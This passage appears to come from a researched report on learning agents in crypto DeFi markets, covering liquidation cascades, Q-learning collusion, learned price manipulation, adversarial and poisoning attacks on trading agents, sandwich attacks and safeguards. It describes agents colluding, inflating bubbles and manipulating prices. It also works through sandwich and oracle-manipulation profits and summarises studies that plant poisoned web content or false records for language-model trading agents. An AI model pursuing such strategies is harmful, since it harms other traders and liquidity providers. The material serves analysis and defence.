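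Third, liquidity providers may withdraw from the pool. If they had withdrawn half its reserves, selling 42 ETH would have cut the price to 1,596 USDC and raised only 72,648 USDC, less than the 75,000 the liquidator had repaid. A liquidator who had to sell at once would therefore take less collateral or leave the loan alone. Fewer liquidations would be worth carrying out, so some of the risk would move from other borrowers to the protocol and its depositors.

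### Did learning agents take part?

None of these accounts identifies a learning agent in the October crash. Amberdata comes closest, correctly calling the burst of liquidations "algorithmic, not human decision-making", but the algorithm that closes a failing position is the exchange's own and follows fixed rules. Hyperliquid publishes its rules for liquidations and ADL, which *Autodeleveraging as Online Learning* (2026) describes as deterministic, meaning that the same accounts and prices always produce the same closures. The market makers' automated risk controls could be equally simple, such as a rule that cancels all orders when volatility passes a certain level.

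The liquidators on Aave were plainly automated too. Sevim and Torres studied three blockchains on which nobody can see pending transactions, so liquidators can't tell exactly when a new oracle price will arrive. On 10 October, 64 of the 113 liquidators sent repeated identical transactions, hoping one would land right after the update. For the busiest of them on the Arbitrum blockchain, 99% of these transactions failed. A programmer could write this strategy in a few lines, so it isn't evidence of learning.

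A single operator's methods could still matter a great deal, because a few operators carry out many of the liquidations. *A Multi-Venue Solana/DeFi Microstructure Data Corpus* (2026) records 18,750 liquidations on Aave's main Ethereum market, 46% of them carried out by five liquidators.

Research that applies machine learning to the crash can be mistaken for evidence of who was trading at the time. *Explainable Patterns in Cryptocurrency Microstructure* (2026), for instance, uses 10 October to test how the researchers' own trading model performs on data from a crash.

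Public data can't show whether learning agents took part in liquidation cascades. Binance no longer publishes a record of individual liquidations, according to *Where does the criticality live?* (2026), which examines seven cascades and has to infer forced sales from other figures. The public records of Hyperliquid and Aave are more complete but don't identify the software behind a trade.

To attribute part of a crash to learning agents, investigators would need order records that identify each trader and disclosures from operators about how they produced their trading rules. They could then replay the crash with a simple fixed rule in place of each learned policy and compare the sales. This comparison matters because, in the two-loan example, fixed rules and liquidators seeking an immediate profit were enough to cut the price by 15%.

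## Learning agents that collude or manipulate prices

Fixed rules can turn a price fall into a cascade, and a trader who can start the fall may profit from it. A learning agent could find such a strategy without its owner intending it, because training reinforces whatever earns the reward. Several agents could also learn to stop competing with one another, at the expense of other traders. Researchers have produced both kinds of behaviour in simulated markets, but none of those simulations modelled DeFi or involved real money.

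### How agents can collude without communicating

Suppose a token trades at $100 and two agents know that it will soon be worth $112. Every unit they buy raises the price by $1, and both pay the final price after all orders are in.

| First agent buys | Second agent buys | Price | First agent's profit | Second agent's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | $108 | $16 | $16 |
| 3 | 3 | $106 | $18 | $18 |
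| 4 | 3 | $107 | $20 | $15 |

Each agent earns more by buying four units than three, whatever the other does. Competing agents therefore buy four and make $16 each, although they would make $18 each if both bought three.

People in this position could agree to buy three. Agents that can't communicate can get the same result if cheating leads to punishment. An agent that buys four while the other buys three gains an extra $2. If both then buy four for the next two periods, the cheat loses $2 in each. Even if each period of delay reduces the value of a profit or loss by 5%, those losses total $3.70, more than the $2 gained by cheating. The agents don't need to see each other's orders, because they can infer the extra purchase from a price of $107 instead of $106. Cheating is harder to detect if other people's random orders also move the price.

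### Learned punishment in quiet markets, bad luck in noisy ones

Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, tested whether Q-learning agents reach such an arrangement on their own. Two agents traded a new asset in each period. Each agent observed the asset's value and the previous period's price and value, and its reward was its own profit. The market also had traders who placed random orders, investors who bought when the price was low and sold when it was high, and a market maker who set the price.

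When there was little random trading, the agents' profits were about 75% of the way from the competitive level to that of a perfect cartel. This was roughly 10% above the competitive level, or $17.50 instead of $16 in the example.

The agents had learned to punish each other for trading aggressively. When the researchers forced one agent to trade more aggressively for a single period, both agents traded aggressively in the next, and both earned less than usual. Unexpected outside orders could set off the same response. An order worth 0.25% of an agent's typical order had no effect on average, but orders worth 2.5%, 11.5% and 15% all led to similar bursts of aggressive trading. When the agents could no longer observe the previous price, their extra profits disappeared.

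Dou and colleagues explain how this can develop without any strategic reasoning. As random exploration fades, the agents first trade aggressively against each other and gradually lower their estimates of what aggressive trading earns. Through occasional exploration, they then learn that cautious trading earns more after a period in which the price moved only moderately. Once both agents trade cautiously, price moves stay moderate, so the pattern sustains itself. After a large price move, aggressive trading still has the highest estimated value, so the agents return to it, which acts as the punishment.

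In the noisiest markets, random orders were about as large as the agents' own, so an agent could infer little from the price about what the other had done. Profits were still well above the competitive level, this time because unlucky losses led the agents to avoid large trades. Suppose random purchases push the price in the example up by another $10. An agent that bought four units while the other bought three now loses $20, instead of the $12 it would have lost by buying three. After a few such losses, its estimate of the profit from large trades can fall so low that it stops making them and never finds out that they pay better on average. Good luck has no such lasting effect, because the agent repeats a trade it has overvalued until the estimate comes down.

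When the researchers forced an agent in this noisy market to trade aggressively, it earned more at the other agent's expense. The other agent didn't respond, and the first went back to smaller trades. The researchers call this "artificial stupidity", in contrast to the "artificial intelligence" of the punishing agents.

Goldstein later summarised these results in *AI Trading in Financial Markets* as collusion at low and high noise but not in between. In the original simulations, however, profits were lowest at intermediate noise but stayed above the competitive level throughout. The model's parameters imply that punishment was the main mechanism when random orders were below about 3% of the size of an agent's own, and that abandoned trades became the main mechanism above about 20%.

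This kind of collusion would not by itself deepen a crash. Colluding agents trade less on what they know, so if the token's value dropped by $12, its price would at first fall by $6 instead of $8. The harm is that the price stays wrong for longer, and Dou and colleagues also found that the market became less liquid. But agents that have learned to punish cheating could mistake a burst of forced selling for it and trade aggressively when prices are already moving quickly. The researchers did not simulate a crash, so this is only a possibility.

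### Would agents have time to learn this?

The simulated agents needed between 20 million and 50 billion periods to settle on a strategy. Even 20 million periods would take almost 2,300 years at one decision an hour, or 7.6 years at one decision per Ethereum block (about every 12 seconds). Yang (2025), discussing the study in slides of the same title, doubts that traders train agents for so long and points out that market conditions would change in the meantime.

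Dou and colleagues reply, in effect, that firms train agents in simulators, which can get through long training quickly. This answers the objection about time, but the two agents in their experiment learned together from the start. Rival firms would train their agents separately, so each agent would face opponents it had not trained with, and its punishments might not work against them.

Newer algorithms can learn to collude with far less experience than tabular Q-learning. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (Frick, 2026) simulated two firms repeatedly setting prices with soft actor-critic. This algorithm uses neural networks that learn about similar prices at the same time, whereas tabular Q-learning updates one table entry at a time. Within 50,000 periods, profits rose to an average of about 30% of the way from the competitive to the monopoly level. If the firms set prices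 hourly, 50,000 periods would take about six years; if they set them every Ethereum block, it would take about a week.

High prices could also mean that the algorithms had failed to learn to compete. Frick therefore forced one firm to undercut the other for a single period. Undercutting was unprofitable in 36% of these tests, and in those cases the other firm typically cut its own price before both gradually raised prices again. But undercutting was also unprofitable in 41% of tests run after only 10,000 periods, when prices were still close to the competitive level. A firm that already charges a competitive price has little to gain from undercutting, so an unprofitable undercut isn't enough to show collusion.

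Frick's result weakens the objection about training time, but it doesn't show that trading agents would collude as quickly. Frick's simulated firms saw each other's prices exactly, and demand had no random element. In Dou and colleagues' market, each agent had to infer what the other had done from a price that random orders also moved.

A related objection is that tabular Q-learning is too simple to represent the agents firms would use. *Exploring Competitive and Collusive Behaviors in Algorithmic Pricing with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Deng, Schiffer and Bichler, 2025) found that PPO and DQN generally set prices closer to the competitive level than tabular Q-learning did. High prices were even less likely when different algorithms competed, such as PPO against DQN. Frick, by contrast, reports that PPO reached more than 80% of the possible extra profit in around 5,000 periods by always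 charging high prices, without punishing rivals. The studies used different markets and settings, so neither result settles how a PPO trading agent would behave.

The type of learner also matters when investors might all withdraw at once. *Ex Machina* (Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026) compared Q-learning agents and language models as investors deciding whether to withdraw from a fund. The Q-learning agents coordinated well, but they withdrew too much when there was a risk of default, which made the fund more fragile. The language models held more varied beliefs and were harder to predict. In Yang's model of speculative attacks on a currency, by contrast, Q-learning agents attacked less often and so avoided setting off crises. A learner's caution can therefore stabilise or destabilise a market, depending on whether the cautious choice is to stay or to leave.

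### The dispute over the word "collusion"

Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects that collusion requires a secret agreement, whereas Dou and colleagues say their agents had no agreement, communication or intent. They define collusion by its results, requiring that agents earn more than they would in competition and that each could make a short-term gain at the others' expense by trading more aggressively. The researchers acknowledge that the agents in noisy markets would not count as colluding under a stricter definition that requires punishment.

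*The Illusion of Collusion* (Douglas, Provost and Sundararajan, 2026) shows that even simple learners can meet a definition of collusion based on results. In the study, pairs of learners repeatedly chose between a high and a low price. Each learner observed only its own choices and profits and had no information that a competitor existed.

Two identical learners that never act at random always make the same choice as each other. In the trading example, each would record a profit of $18 when both bought three units and $16 when both bought four. Neither would ever record the $20 it could earn by buying four while the other bought three, so both would settle on three. Douglas and colleagues prove that such pairs always end up with the seemingly collusive result. Pairs that keep exploring at random never end up with it in the long run, and pairs whose exploration fades sometimes do.

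Other traders lose the same amount whichever definition applies, but prevention depends on the mechanism. Hiding past prices from the agents removed the extra profits in the quiet market of Dou and colleagues, but it would not affect identical learners that never used a rival's prices. Copies of the same agent run by different DeFi users could be such learners. The dispute over the definition also affects the legal response, since competition law usually depends on evidence of communication or intent.

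### Agents that create a bubble and sell out together

A second study by the same three researchers, *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (Dou, 2026), examines instability more directly. Its simulated market includes trend-followers, like the herd-followers in Aldridge's model, and arbitrageurs who can trade only limited amounts against a mispricing. The learning agents have a planning module that estimates how today's trades will affect later prices and profits.

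When good news arrives, the agents buy together and push the price above the asset's fundamental value. Trend-followers buy as well, which pushes it up further. The agents then sell to them, and the price falls back in what Goldstein (2026) calls, in a presentation, a "crash-like reversal". After bad news, the agents can do the opposite by selling together, waiting for trend-followers to sell too, and buying back below the fundamental value. Unlike the riders described earlier, who trade ahead of a move that herd-followers are about to prolong, these agents help create the move.

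Cooperation is harder here than in the first study. Once a bubble is large, each agent can gain by selling before the others. If an agent refuses to help inflate the bubble, the others can do little to punish it, because a bubble that never forms leaves no profits to take away. In the simulations, the agents overcame both problems by learning a more complicated set of price triggers. When trend-following was strong, they settled on strategies that created bubbles and made the market considerably more fragile.

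This is the clearest evidence that learning agents could cause a price swing rather than just join one. The result depends on the planning module, since agents using basic Q-learning did not create bubbles. It also depends on trend-followers who keep following the price after repeatedly losing money to the same strategy, whereas real ones might run out of money or give up.

### A round trip that starts and ends with nothing

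Manipulation does not always need a group. Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo (2026), in *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?*, trained a single agent that starts with no holdings, trades in 21 steps and must end with no holdings. Since it begins and ends with nothing, it can make a profit on average only through the effect of its own trades on the price. For a purchase of v units, the model is

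new price = old price + 0.0001 × v^0.1 + random change

price paid = old price + 0.0003 × v

A sale lowers both prices in the same way. The exponent of 0.1 makes manipulation possible because doubling an order increases its lasting effect on the price by only 7%. Many small purchases therefore raise the price by more than one large sale of the same total size lowers it.

Suppose a trader buys 0.05 units in each of the first 20 steps and sells the whole unit in the last step. The purchases raise the price by 0.00148 in total. On average, the trader buys at 0.00072 above the starting price and sells at 0.00118 above it, for a profit of 0.00046.

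The agent used DDPG and was not told how orders affect prices. Over 500 practice runs, it learned this same pattern of steady buying followed by one large sale. The researchers compared it with a model-based trader that knew the form of the equations but had to estimate their three parameters from 500 or 5,000 simulated orders. They also calculated a strategy using the true parameters. The table gives average profits in units of 0.0001.

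| Trader | Low volatility (0.002) | Medium volatility (0.003) | High volatility (0.0168) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning agent, 500 runs | 5 | 5 | 11 |
| Model-based, 500 orders | −1,071 | −2,562 | −5,942 |
| Model-based, 5,000 orders | 13 | 1 | −4,082 |
| True numbers known | 23 | 25 | 48 |

The learning agent's profit was statistically significant at low and medium volatility. The model-based trader with ten times as much data did better on average at low volatility, but its profit at medium volatility was close to zero. At high volatility, neither method produced a reliable profit, and even the results of the trader that knew the true numbers could easily have been luck.

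The learning agent did well partly because it traded very little. Judging by the spread of its profits, it bought around 0.05 units a step, although it could have bought up to 15. The model-based trader treated poor estimates as exact and often traded far too much. A version that allowed for errors in its estimates would probably have lost much less.

It is also unclear how much the agent discovered. The published reward function gives it a positive reward for each purchase, in proportion to the price, and subtracts a trading cost. Tsaknaki and colleagues acknowledge that this explains why it buys first, and when they reversed the sign, it sold first. In both cases the agent must end with no holdings, so it has to make the opposite trade at the end, and in this market that pattern happens to be profitable. The profit also depends on the assumed exponent. Under the square-root rule discussed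 earlier (an exponent of 0.5), the best strategy using one purchase size and one sale size would earn only about 5% as much.

The failure at high volatility suggests that an agent would struggle to learn this kind of manipulation from its results in a turbulent market. Higher volatility doesn't change the average profit from a given strategy, but it makes each result depend more on luck. With an average profit of 0.0005, it would take about 400 round trips to distinguish the agent's profit from zero at low volatility, and about 29,000 at high volatility. The researchers based the high level on Microsoft's shares in April 2018, and volatility in a crash would be higher.

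However, volatility rises in the model without the market becoming thinner, whereas in a crash the same order may also move the price further. If the price impact of orders grew as fast as volatility, the profits from manipulation would grow in proportion to the random gains and losses that obscure them, and manipulation would be as easy to learn as in the calm market. The result therefore applies best to a volatile market that stays deep.

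### What would make manipulation pay in DeFi

Results from a simulated market may not hold in a real one if the two markets differ. In Dou and colleagues' simulations, changing the amount of random trading was enough to replace one form of collusion with another. Goldstein argues that concerns about external validity, meaning whether results hold outside the laboratory, are "unlikely to arise" with AI agents because they don't know that they are in an experiment. This argument addresses only the smaller problem that people may act differently when studied.

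Some features of DeFi could strengthen collusion, while others could weaken it. A blockchain publishes every trade, so an agent could observe its rivals' trades directly instead of inferring them from the price. When Dou and colleagues let their agents also observe past order flow, collusion became stronger. But anyone can start trading in a pool, and adding competitors weakened collusion in the same study.

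The pricing formula strongly affects whether manipulation is profitable. The strategy that Tsaknaki and colleagues studied cannot make money in a constant-product pool where nobody else trades. In the earlier pool of 100 ETH and 200,000 USDC, an agent that buys 4.76 ETH for 10,000 USDC and sells them back receives exactly 10,000 USDC, however it splits its orders. With a 0.3% fee, the agent loses about 59 USDC on the round trip. The same is true of concentrated liquidity as long as nobody moves the liquidity between the trades.

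The agent therefore needs another source of profit, which trend-followers could provide. Suppose it makes the earlier sale of 5.26 ETH for 10,000 USDC, and trend-followers respond by selling enough ETH to take out another 10,000 USDC. The agent can now buy back its 5.26 ETH for 8,950 USDC, a gain of 1,050 USDC before fees. Even about 600 USDC worth of ETH sales by trend-followers would be enough to cover its fees. But if arbitrageurs first bring the price back to 2,000 USDC, replacing the ETH on another market costs the agent 526 USDC more than it received. This manipulation is most plausible when a token trades mainly in one pool, or when arbitrageurs are short of money or can't get their transactions through.

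The agent can also profit at the expense of liquidity providers who add liquidity at the manipulated price. If it buys 4.76 ETH for 10,000 USDC and providers then double the pool's depth at the new price of 2,205, it can sell the ETH for 10,244 USDC, a gain of 244 before fees. Because the pool is deeper, the sale lowers the price by less than the purchase raised it.

An agent can gain more from manipulating a pool's price when a loan relies on that price. The earlier loan of 12,000 USDC against 10 ETH becomes unsafe if ETH falls below 1,500 USDC. An agent can push the price there by selling about 15.5 ETH to the pool for 26,800 USDC. It then repays half the loan, 6,000 USDC, and with a 5% bonus receives 4.2 ETH, worth 8,400 USDC on other markets. If it can buy its own ETH back from the pool before anyone else trades, it pays about 170 USDC in fees and gains roughly 2,200 USDC after them.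 If arbitrageurs trade first, it loses about 1,700 USDC.

A smart contract can remove that risk by carrying out all the steps in one transaction. The manipulation still fails if the lending protocol takes its price from several markets, as Aave mostly does. An agent can also do the reverse, inflating a token's price and borrowing against it, as the simulated attacker does in *Auto.gov*.

An agent trained on recorded prices couldn't learn any of this. Even in a simulator that responds to its orders, random exploration would rarely combine a large sale, a liquidation and a repurchase in the right order. The agent would find the strategy much more easily if its designer made "sell, liquidate and buy back" a single action, but then most of the idea would have come from the designer.

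## How adversaries exploit trading agents

The manipulators described in the last section make money from anyone who follows the trend. An opponent can also target one agent by studying its reactions and trading so that it reacts badly. Because every trade moves the price and every new order changes the list of orders waiting at an exchange, the opponent can change what the agent observes without breaking into its software.

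The attack is profitable if the opponent gains more from the agent's response than it spends moving the market. A fixed policy makes that response easier to predict, because what the opponent has already learned about it remains true. The crypto trader described earlier acts once an hour and changes its exposure in steps of one half, so anyone who knew this and its holdings would also know when it might trade and how much. An opponent can also deliberately cause a distribution shift by creating unfamiliar conditions in which the agent chooses badly.

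### A learned attack on three stock traders

Ataiefard and Hemmati (2023), in *Gray-box Adversarial Attack of Deep Reinforcement Learning-based Trading Agents*, trained one learning agent to attack others in a simulated stock exchange. The victims were a simple agent whose single network chose actions and estimated future rewards, an ensemble that used whichever of three algorithms had performed best, and an undisclosed agent from a commercial partner. All three had finished training before the adversary entered the market with a budget equal to theirs. Victim and adversary could both trade every 20 milliseconds. The researchers compared 50 simulated trading days with and without the attack in each of three market set-ups.

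The adversary's reward was, in outline,

α × (cash + fall in portfolio value) + change in the victim's action probability

where α is a weight. The paper is unclear about whose portfolio it means, but the victim's is more likely, because a fall raises the reward. The last term compares the probability the victim gave to its chosen action before the adversary's order with the probability it gave to its choice afterwards. If the victim would have bought with a probability of 0.9 and now sells with a probability of 0.6, the term is 0.3. As published, it would be zero if the victim switched from buying to selling with equal confidence, although that is the bigger change.

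The attack cut profits per trading step by an average of 139.4% for the simple agent, 93.7% for the ensemble and 85.5% for the commercial agent. A cut of more than 100% turns a profit into a loss. Over a whole day, the victims' profits fell by 64% to 95%, depending on the victim and the market. Falls of that size would still leave a profit, which seems inconsistent with the victims' negative average rewards under attack. For the simple agent and the ensemble, the reward was the change in portfolio value, so a negative average should mean a loss over the day.

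Only 10% to 18% of the victims' losses came from trading directly with the adversary. Ataiefard and Hemmati conclude that the adversary did harm mostly by putting the order book into states the victims had not seen in training. But they did not compare the adversary with a trader that placed equally large orders at random, so some of the damage may have come from having another big trader in the market.

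The adversary lost 14% to 43% of its own portfolio. The paper presents this as cheap compared with the victims' losses, but it measures those losses as a share of the victims' profit rather than their capital. The adversary's owner would need another source of gain, such as a bet elsewhere on the same price, to make the attack worthwhile.

#### Did it use only public information?

Ataiefard and Hemmati describe the attack as needing only the state of the market and the victim's chosen action, which they say many platforms make public. During training, however, the adversary also received the victim's inputs and profit from each action, and the adversary's reward used the victim's action probabilities, which no exchange publishes. The adversary didn't need the victim's code or network weights, but it needed far more information than an outsider watching the market would have. Someone who could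 run a copy of the agent, for example by subscribing to the same trading service, might get closer to this level of access.

### Attacks since 2023

Newer research suggests that an attacker doesn't have to be the victim's direct opponent. *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trained neutral agents to make learning agents fail in settings that included the video game StarCraft II. Neither retraining the victims against their attackers nor the existing defences tested gave adequate protection. Games differ greatly from markets, but most traders in a pool are likewise not a trading agent's direct opponents.

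Recent attacks on trading systems have mostly targeted language models through the information they read. *Poisoning Agentic Alpha* (2026) planted manipulated web content for teams of trading agents to find, and separately tampered with one agent's instructions. None of the four team structures tested was inherently robust. Majority voting helped only while the compromised agents were too few to win the vote, and a compromised final decision-maker could overrule everyone else. The attacks that changed the most decisions did not reliably cause the largest losses, so changes in action probability may be a poor measure of harm.

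*TradeTrap* (2025) added false trades to the files where agents tracked their holdings. The agents became passive rather than reckless and kept their money in the wrong stocks. An owner might take much longer to notice this than reckless trading. The hourly crypto trader reads no web pages, but its own position is one of its inputs, so a false record could mislead it too.

Defences have focused on a different kind of adversary, one that chooses unfavourable market conditions but doesn't study the agent's past trades. *Robust Market Making with Hawkes Order Flow and Price Impact* (2026) trains a market maker against such an adversary, an approach that *Robust Market Making* (2025) traces to earlier work by Spooner and Savani.

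### What a blockchain gives away

A public blockchain records a wallet address with every trade. On a stock exchange, traders usually can't see who placed an order, so an opponent first has to work out which orders belong to the agent. With blockchain records, an opponent can match a wallet's past trades with the market conditions at the time and train a model to predict the next trade. An agent that decides every hour provides 8,760 examples a year, counting the hours in which it does nothing. An opponent can also estimate the agent's action probabilities, which the blockchain doesn't show, from how often the wallet bought or sold in similar conditions.

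Loans are also public, so anyone can see which borrowers will soon have to sell. Pending orders on Ethereum are visible unless they are sent privately. This allows an attacker to use the trick described earlier, known as a *sandwich*, of buying just before a victim's purchase and selling just after it.

### How a loose price limit becomes a loss

Traders protect themselves with a price limit, or *slippage tolerance*. The order goes through only if

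tokens received ≥ (1 − s) × tokens expected

where s is the tolerance. *The Walls Have Ears* (2025) uses this condition to show when a sandwich succeeds. If the opponent pushes the price too far, the victim's order fails and there is nothing to exploit.

The small pool holds 100 ETH and 200,000 USDC and charges a 0.3% fee. A victim sends an order to spend 10,000 USDC, expecting 4.75 ETH, and sets a tolerance of 5%, so it will accept as little as 4.51 ETH. An opponent sees the order and buys 2.59 ETH first, for 5,338 USDC. The victim's order then goes through at its limit and pushes the price up further. The opponent sells its 2.59 ETH for 5,827 USDC, gaining 489 USDC before gas. The victim receives 5% less ETH than it expected, a loss of about 500 USDC.

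| Victim's tolerance | Opponent spends first (USDC) | Victim receives (ETH) | Opponent's gain before gas (USDC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,035 | 4.70 | 98 |
| 5% | 5,338 | 4.51 | 489 |
| 10% | 11,115 | 4.27 | 974 |
| No limit | 422,000 | 0.51 | 7,270 |

*Price manipulation schemes of new crypto-tokens in decentralized exchanges* (2025) explains that, up to a point, the opponent's best trade pushes the victim exactly to its limit. Beyond that point, the opponent's own fees outweigh the extra gain. In this pool, if the victim's order had no limit, an opponent would have an incentive to commit about 42 times as much money as the victim.

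An agent never encounters sandwich attacks when it trains on recorded prices. If it chooses its own slippage tolerance, training will favour loose limits, because tight limits sometimes make orders fail and loose ones appear to have no downside. Often, though, a developer chose the tolerance once and the agent's policy doesn't control it.

### Wider limits and urgent exits

In volatile markets, even a careful trader has reason to loosen the slippage tolerance. Suppose hourly volatility is 1%, price changes are normally distributed and an order waits 12 seconds for the next block. A tolerance of 0.13% then keeps the risk of a failed order at 1%. If volatility rises to 10% and congestion lengthens the wait to a minute, keeping the risk at 1% requires a tolerance of 3%. The most a sandwich attack can take from a 10,000 USDC order then rises from 13 to 300 USDC. An attacker who pays 20 USDC in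 gas would lose money on the first order but could profit from the second.

Some traders need their trades to go through even at a bad price. A borrower who would lose a 5% bonus to a liquidator may reasonably accept almost 5% less on a sale that prevents the liquidation. Opponents can read the loan and guess how low a price the borrower will accept. An opponent then sells before the borrower and buys back afterwards, so the price briefly falls further than the borrower's sale alone would have pushed it.

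Thin pools also let the opponent gain more with less capital. With a 5% tolerance, the sandwich above would gain only about 190 USDC in a pool ten times as deep, and the opponent would need some 52,000 USDC. If liquidity providers withdrew half of the original pool, the gain would be about 530 USDC and the opponent would need only 2,700 USDC.

### Orders that were supposed to be hidden

Private routes hide many pending orders, but not reliably. In *No Place to Hide*, Heimbach, Solmaz and colleagues (2026) searched six blockchains for sandwich attacks on orders that had some protection against them, covering July 2023 to June 2026. They found 28 million on Solana, where attackers kept about $345 million after fees. They also found 38,567 on Tron, 30,607 on Ethereum and 1,889 on Base, but none by persistent attackers on Arbitrum or Monad.

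On Ethereum, 63% of the victims' orders appeared in the records of at least one auction that shows searchers details of private orders. Searchers in these auctions are allowed to trade after an order but not ahead of it, but a searcher who has the details may be able to send the forbidden trade by another route. Heimbach and colleagues can't prove that the attackers got their information from these auctions.

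Losses from sandwich attacks are mostly small. *Sandwiched and Silent* (2025) confirmed 2,932 sandwiches of private Ethereum orders in November and December 2024, with a median loss of about $27 and a maximum of $2,745. Counts depend heavily on the detection method. According to *How to Serve Your Sandwich?* (2026), about 95% of apparent sandwiches on Ethereum-based networks with private queues fail basic economic checks. Heimbach and colleagues tried to exclude such false positives by counting only bots with at least 100 sandwiches, at least 60% of them profitable.

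Completely hiding a trading agent's orders may not prevent a sandwich attack if the agent is predictable. *How Much Must a Private Mempool Hide?* (2026) analyses an attacker who wants the sandwich to work whatever the size of the hidden order, and so plans for the smallest possible order. The attack may still work if the attacker knows that every relevant order exceeds a certain size. An agent that always trades in fixed steps reveals such a minimum.

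Something similar happened on Base in February and March 2025. Roughly every two minutes, for more than 230 rounds, one of three wallets spent a similar amount of WETH on a different token. A bot bought the token in a block shortly before each purchase and sold it in a block shortly after. Heimbach and colleagues conclude that the bot was predicting the orders rather than reading them. Unless it had some other clue, it must have predicted the token as well as the time and amount.

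The flaw was in the victims' policy, which looks like a simple script rather than a learned rule. The bot earned little by guessing. It made 239 sandwiches with a success rate of 51% and a gross profit of $206, or 86 cents each. Another bot on Base, active in August 2023 when a software fault was leaking pending orders, succeeded 99% of the time and made about $9 per sandwich.

### Bots that took the bait

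In the largest documented case, the victims were themselves sandwich bots. In April 2023, the brothers Anton and James Peraire-Bueno placed eight bait orders with no price limit on Ethereum, and several bots committed very large sums to buy ahead of those orders. The *Post-Mortem* by Flashbots, which maintains software that most Ethereum validators use to obtain blocks, describes the technical side.

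The bots' trades went into a proposed block, which an intermediary called a relay was supposed to keep secret until a validator had committed to publishing it. The brothers controlled the validator whose turn it was. They signed an invalid summary of the block, and a flaw in the relay's code made it reveal the contents anyway. They then published a different block that kept the bots' purchases but replaced the bait with the brothers' own sales of the same tokens to the pools. These sales took out the money the bots had just put in and left the bots with tokens worth almost nothing. In one example from the trial, a bot gave up $2.3 million in USDC for tokens worth $8.25 (Chowdhary, 2026, *The 12-Second Relay Bug Behind the MIT MEV Acquittal*). Flashbots put the total loss at about $20 million and prosecutors at $25 million.

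The attack worked because the bots' policy led them to stake millions on a stranger's orders, the relay's code revealed the block too early, and the validator could then reorder the transactions. Without the relay flaw, the bots would probably have profited at the brothers' expense. Relay operators began installing a fix within hours, but it didn't make the bots any less likely to trade on bait orders. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Two Brothers Arrested for Attacking Ethereum Blockchain and Stealing $25M in Cryptocurrency* alleges that the brothers studied the victims' trading behaviour during months of planning.

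*Defendants' Memorandum of Law in Support of Joint Motions to Dismiss* (2024), which summarises the indictment, describes the bots' trades as pre-programmed, and none of the published accounts suggests that the bots were learning agents. According to the indictment, the trades included a coded condition that the bots' purchases would go through only if the bait order came immediately afterwards. The defence pointed out that the purchases should then have failed. Perhaps the company that assembled the original block enforced the condition, rather than the bots' own contracts, and the condition therefore no longer applied once the brothers built a new block.

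A learning agent might have done no better. In historical data, an order with no price limit looks like the best opportunity available, and an agent trained before April 2023 would have had few examples of bait. The defence memorandum does cite an earlier case from a 2021 news report, in which a trader made $250,000 by "poisoning" front-running bots.

A jury failed to reach a verdict in November 2025, and a federal judge acquitted the brothers on 16 November 2026. The relay had never checked the false fields in the signed summary, so they misled nobody in a way that counts as wire fraud. The judge described Ethereum as "a trustless, highly adversarial environment with no terms of use". Chowdhary notes that the ruling doesn't make such exploits legal in general, but bot owners now have less reason to expect fraud law to protect them.

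Other bots have lost money because attackers exploited errors in how their contracts controlled assets. A better trading policy would not have protected them. *Insecurity Through Obscurity* (2025) examined about 66 million transactions sent to 6,554 MEV bot contracts on Ethereum between January 2021 and May 2025. It confirmed 104 attacks on 36 of the contracts, with total losses of about $2.76 million. The owners had kept the code of all the exploited contracts private, and in 14 cases had also scrambled it to make it harder to analyse. The study doesn't establish whether any of these bots used a learned policy.

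## Safeguards and the evidence for them

A secure contract protects an agent's tokens from theft but not from the agent's own bad trades. Other safeguards restrict what the agent may do, change how it trains, or control the protocol and market around it. Most of the measured results come from simulated markets.

### Limits that the policy can't change

*Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (2026) proposes limits for a DeFi agent that keeps its owner's portfolio close to a target mix. The agent trades only when the mix is more than 2% off target. It may use only approved protocols, such as Uniswap and Aave, and may trade at most 25% of the portfolio's value a day. Software outside the agent enforces these limits, so they hold even if the agent's policy is wrong.

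A daily cap also slows an agent's exit from a position. Under a cap of 5,000 USDC a day, an agent holding AAVE worth 20,000 USDC needs four days to sell it all. If it sells the first 5,000 just before an hour in which the price falls 14.3%, it still loses about 2,100 USDC on the rest.

A loss limit can adapt to conditions. *Learning Stock Trading Policies via Barycenter-Based Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) checks each trade against a maximum drawdown, using a pessimistic forecast of the next return:

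forecast = recent average return − κ × recent volatility

Suppose a portfolio peaked at 10,000 USDC, is now worth 9,500 and has a drawdown limit of 10%, so it must stay above 9,000. The average return is zero and κ is 2. If volatility is 1%, the forecast is a 2% fall and the agent may be fully invested. If volatility is 4%, the forecast is an 8% fall and the agent may invest only 66% of the portfolio.

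The check restricts the agent's trades, but it can't guarantee a limit on losses. If volatility had been 1% and the token then fell 14.3%, the fully invested portfolio would drop to about 8,140 USDC, which is 18.6% below its peak. The forecast uses past volatility, so it is least reliable in the first hour of a crash.

### When many agents share a stop rule

A stop rule sells a holding once its loss reaches a set size. Suppose several agents each hold 20 ETH, bought at 2,000 USDC per ETH, and each sells everything if the price falls to 1,900. They trade in a pool that held 1,000 ETH and 2 million USDC when the price was 2,000. Bad news then lowers the pool's price to 1,900.

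| Agents with this rule | Pool price after they sell | Average price they receive | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,828 | 1,864 | 6.8% |
| 5 | 1,578 | 1,731 | 13.4% |
| 10 | 1,331 | 1,590 | 20.5% |

These figures leave out fees and arbitrage. If ETH still cost 1,900 USDC elsewhere, arbitrageurs would undo most of the fall, although the agents would already have sold at the low prices. If agents were selling on every market at once, the fall could last.

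Varying the stop levels helps only if the gaps between them are larger than the price moves that the sales cause. The first sale takes the price to 1,828, which would trigger a second agent's stop at 1,850 but not one at 1,800.

Backtesting one agent on recorded prices would not reveal this problem, and the two-hour limit that Aldridge proves for a herd-follower's own stress does not cover it either.

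### Constrained learning

An owner can also put the limit into the training itself. *Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (2025) states the problem as

maximise expected discounted reward, subject to CVaR(cost) ≤ c

Here c is the highest acceptable average cost in the worst cases. Training turns this limit into a penalty, λ, which rises while the policy is over the limit and falls while it is under it.

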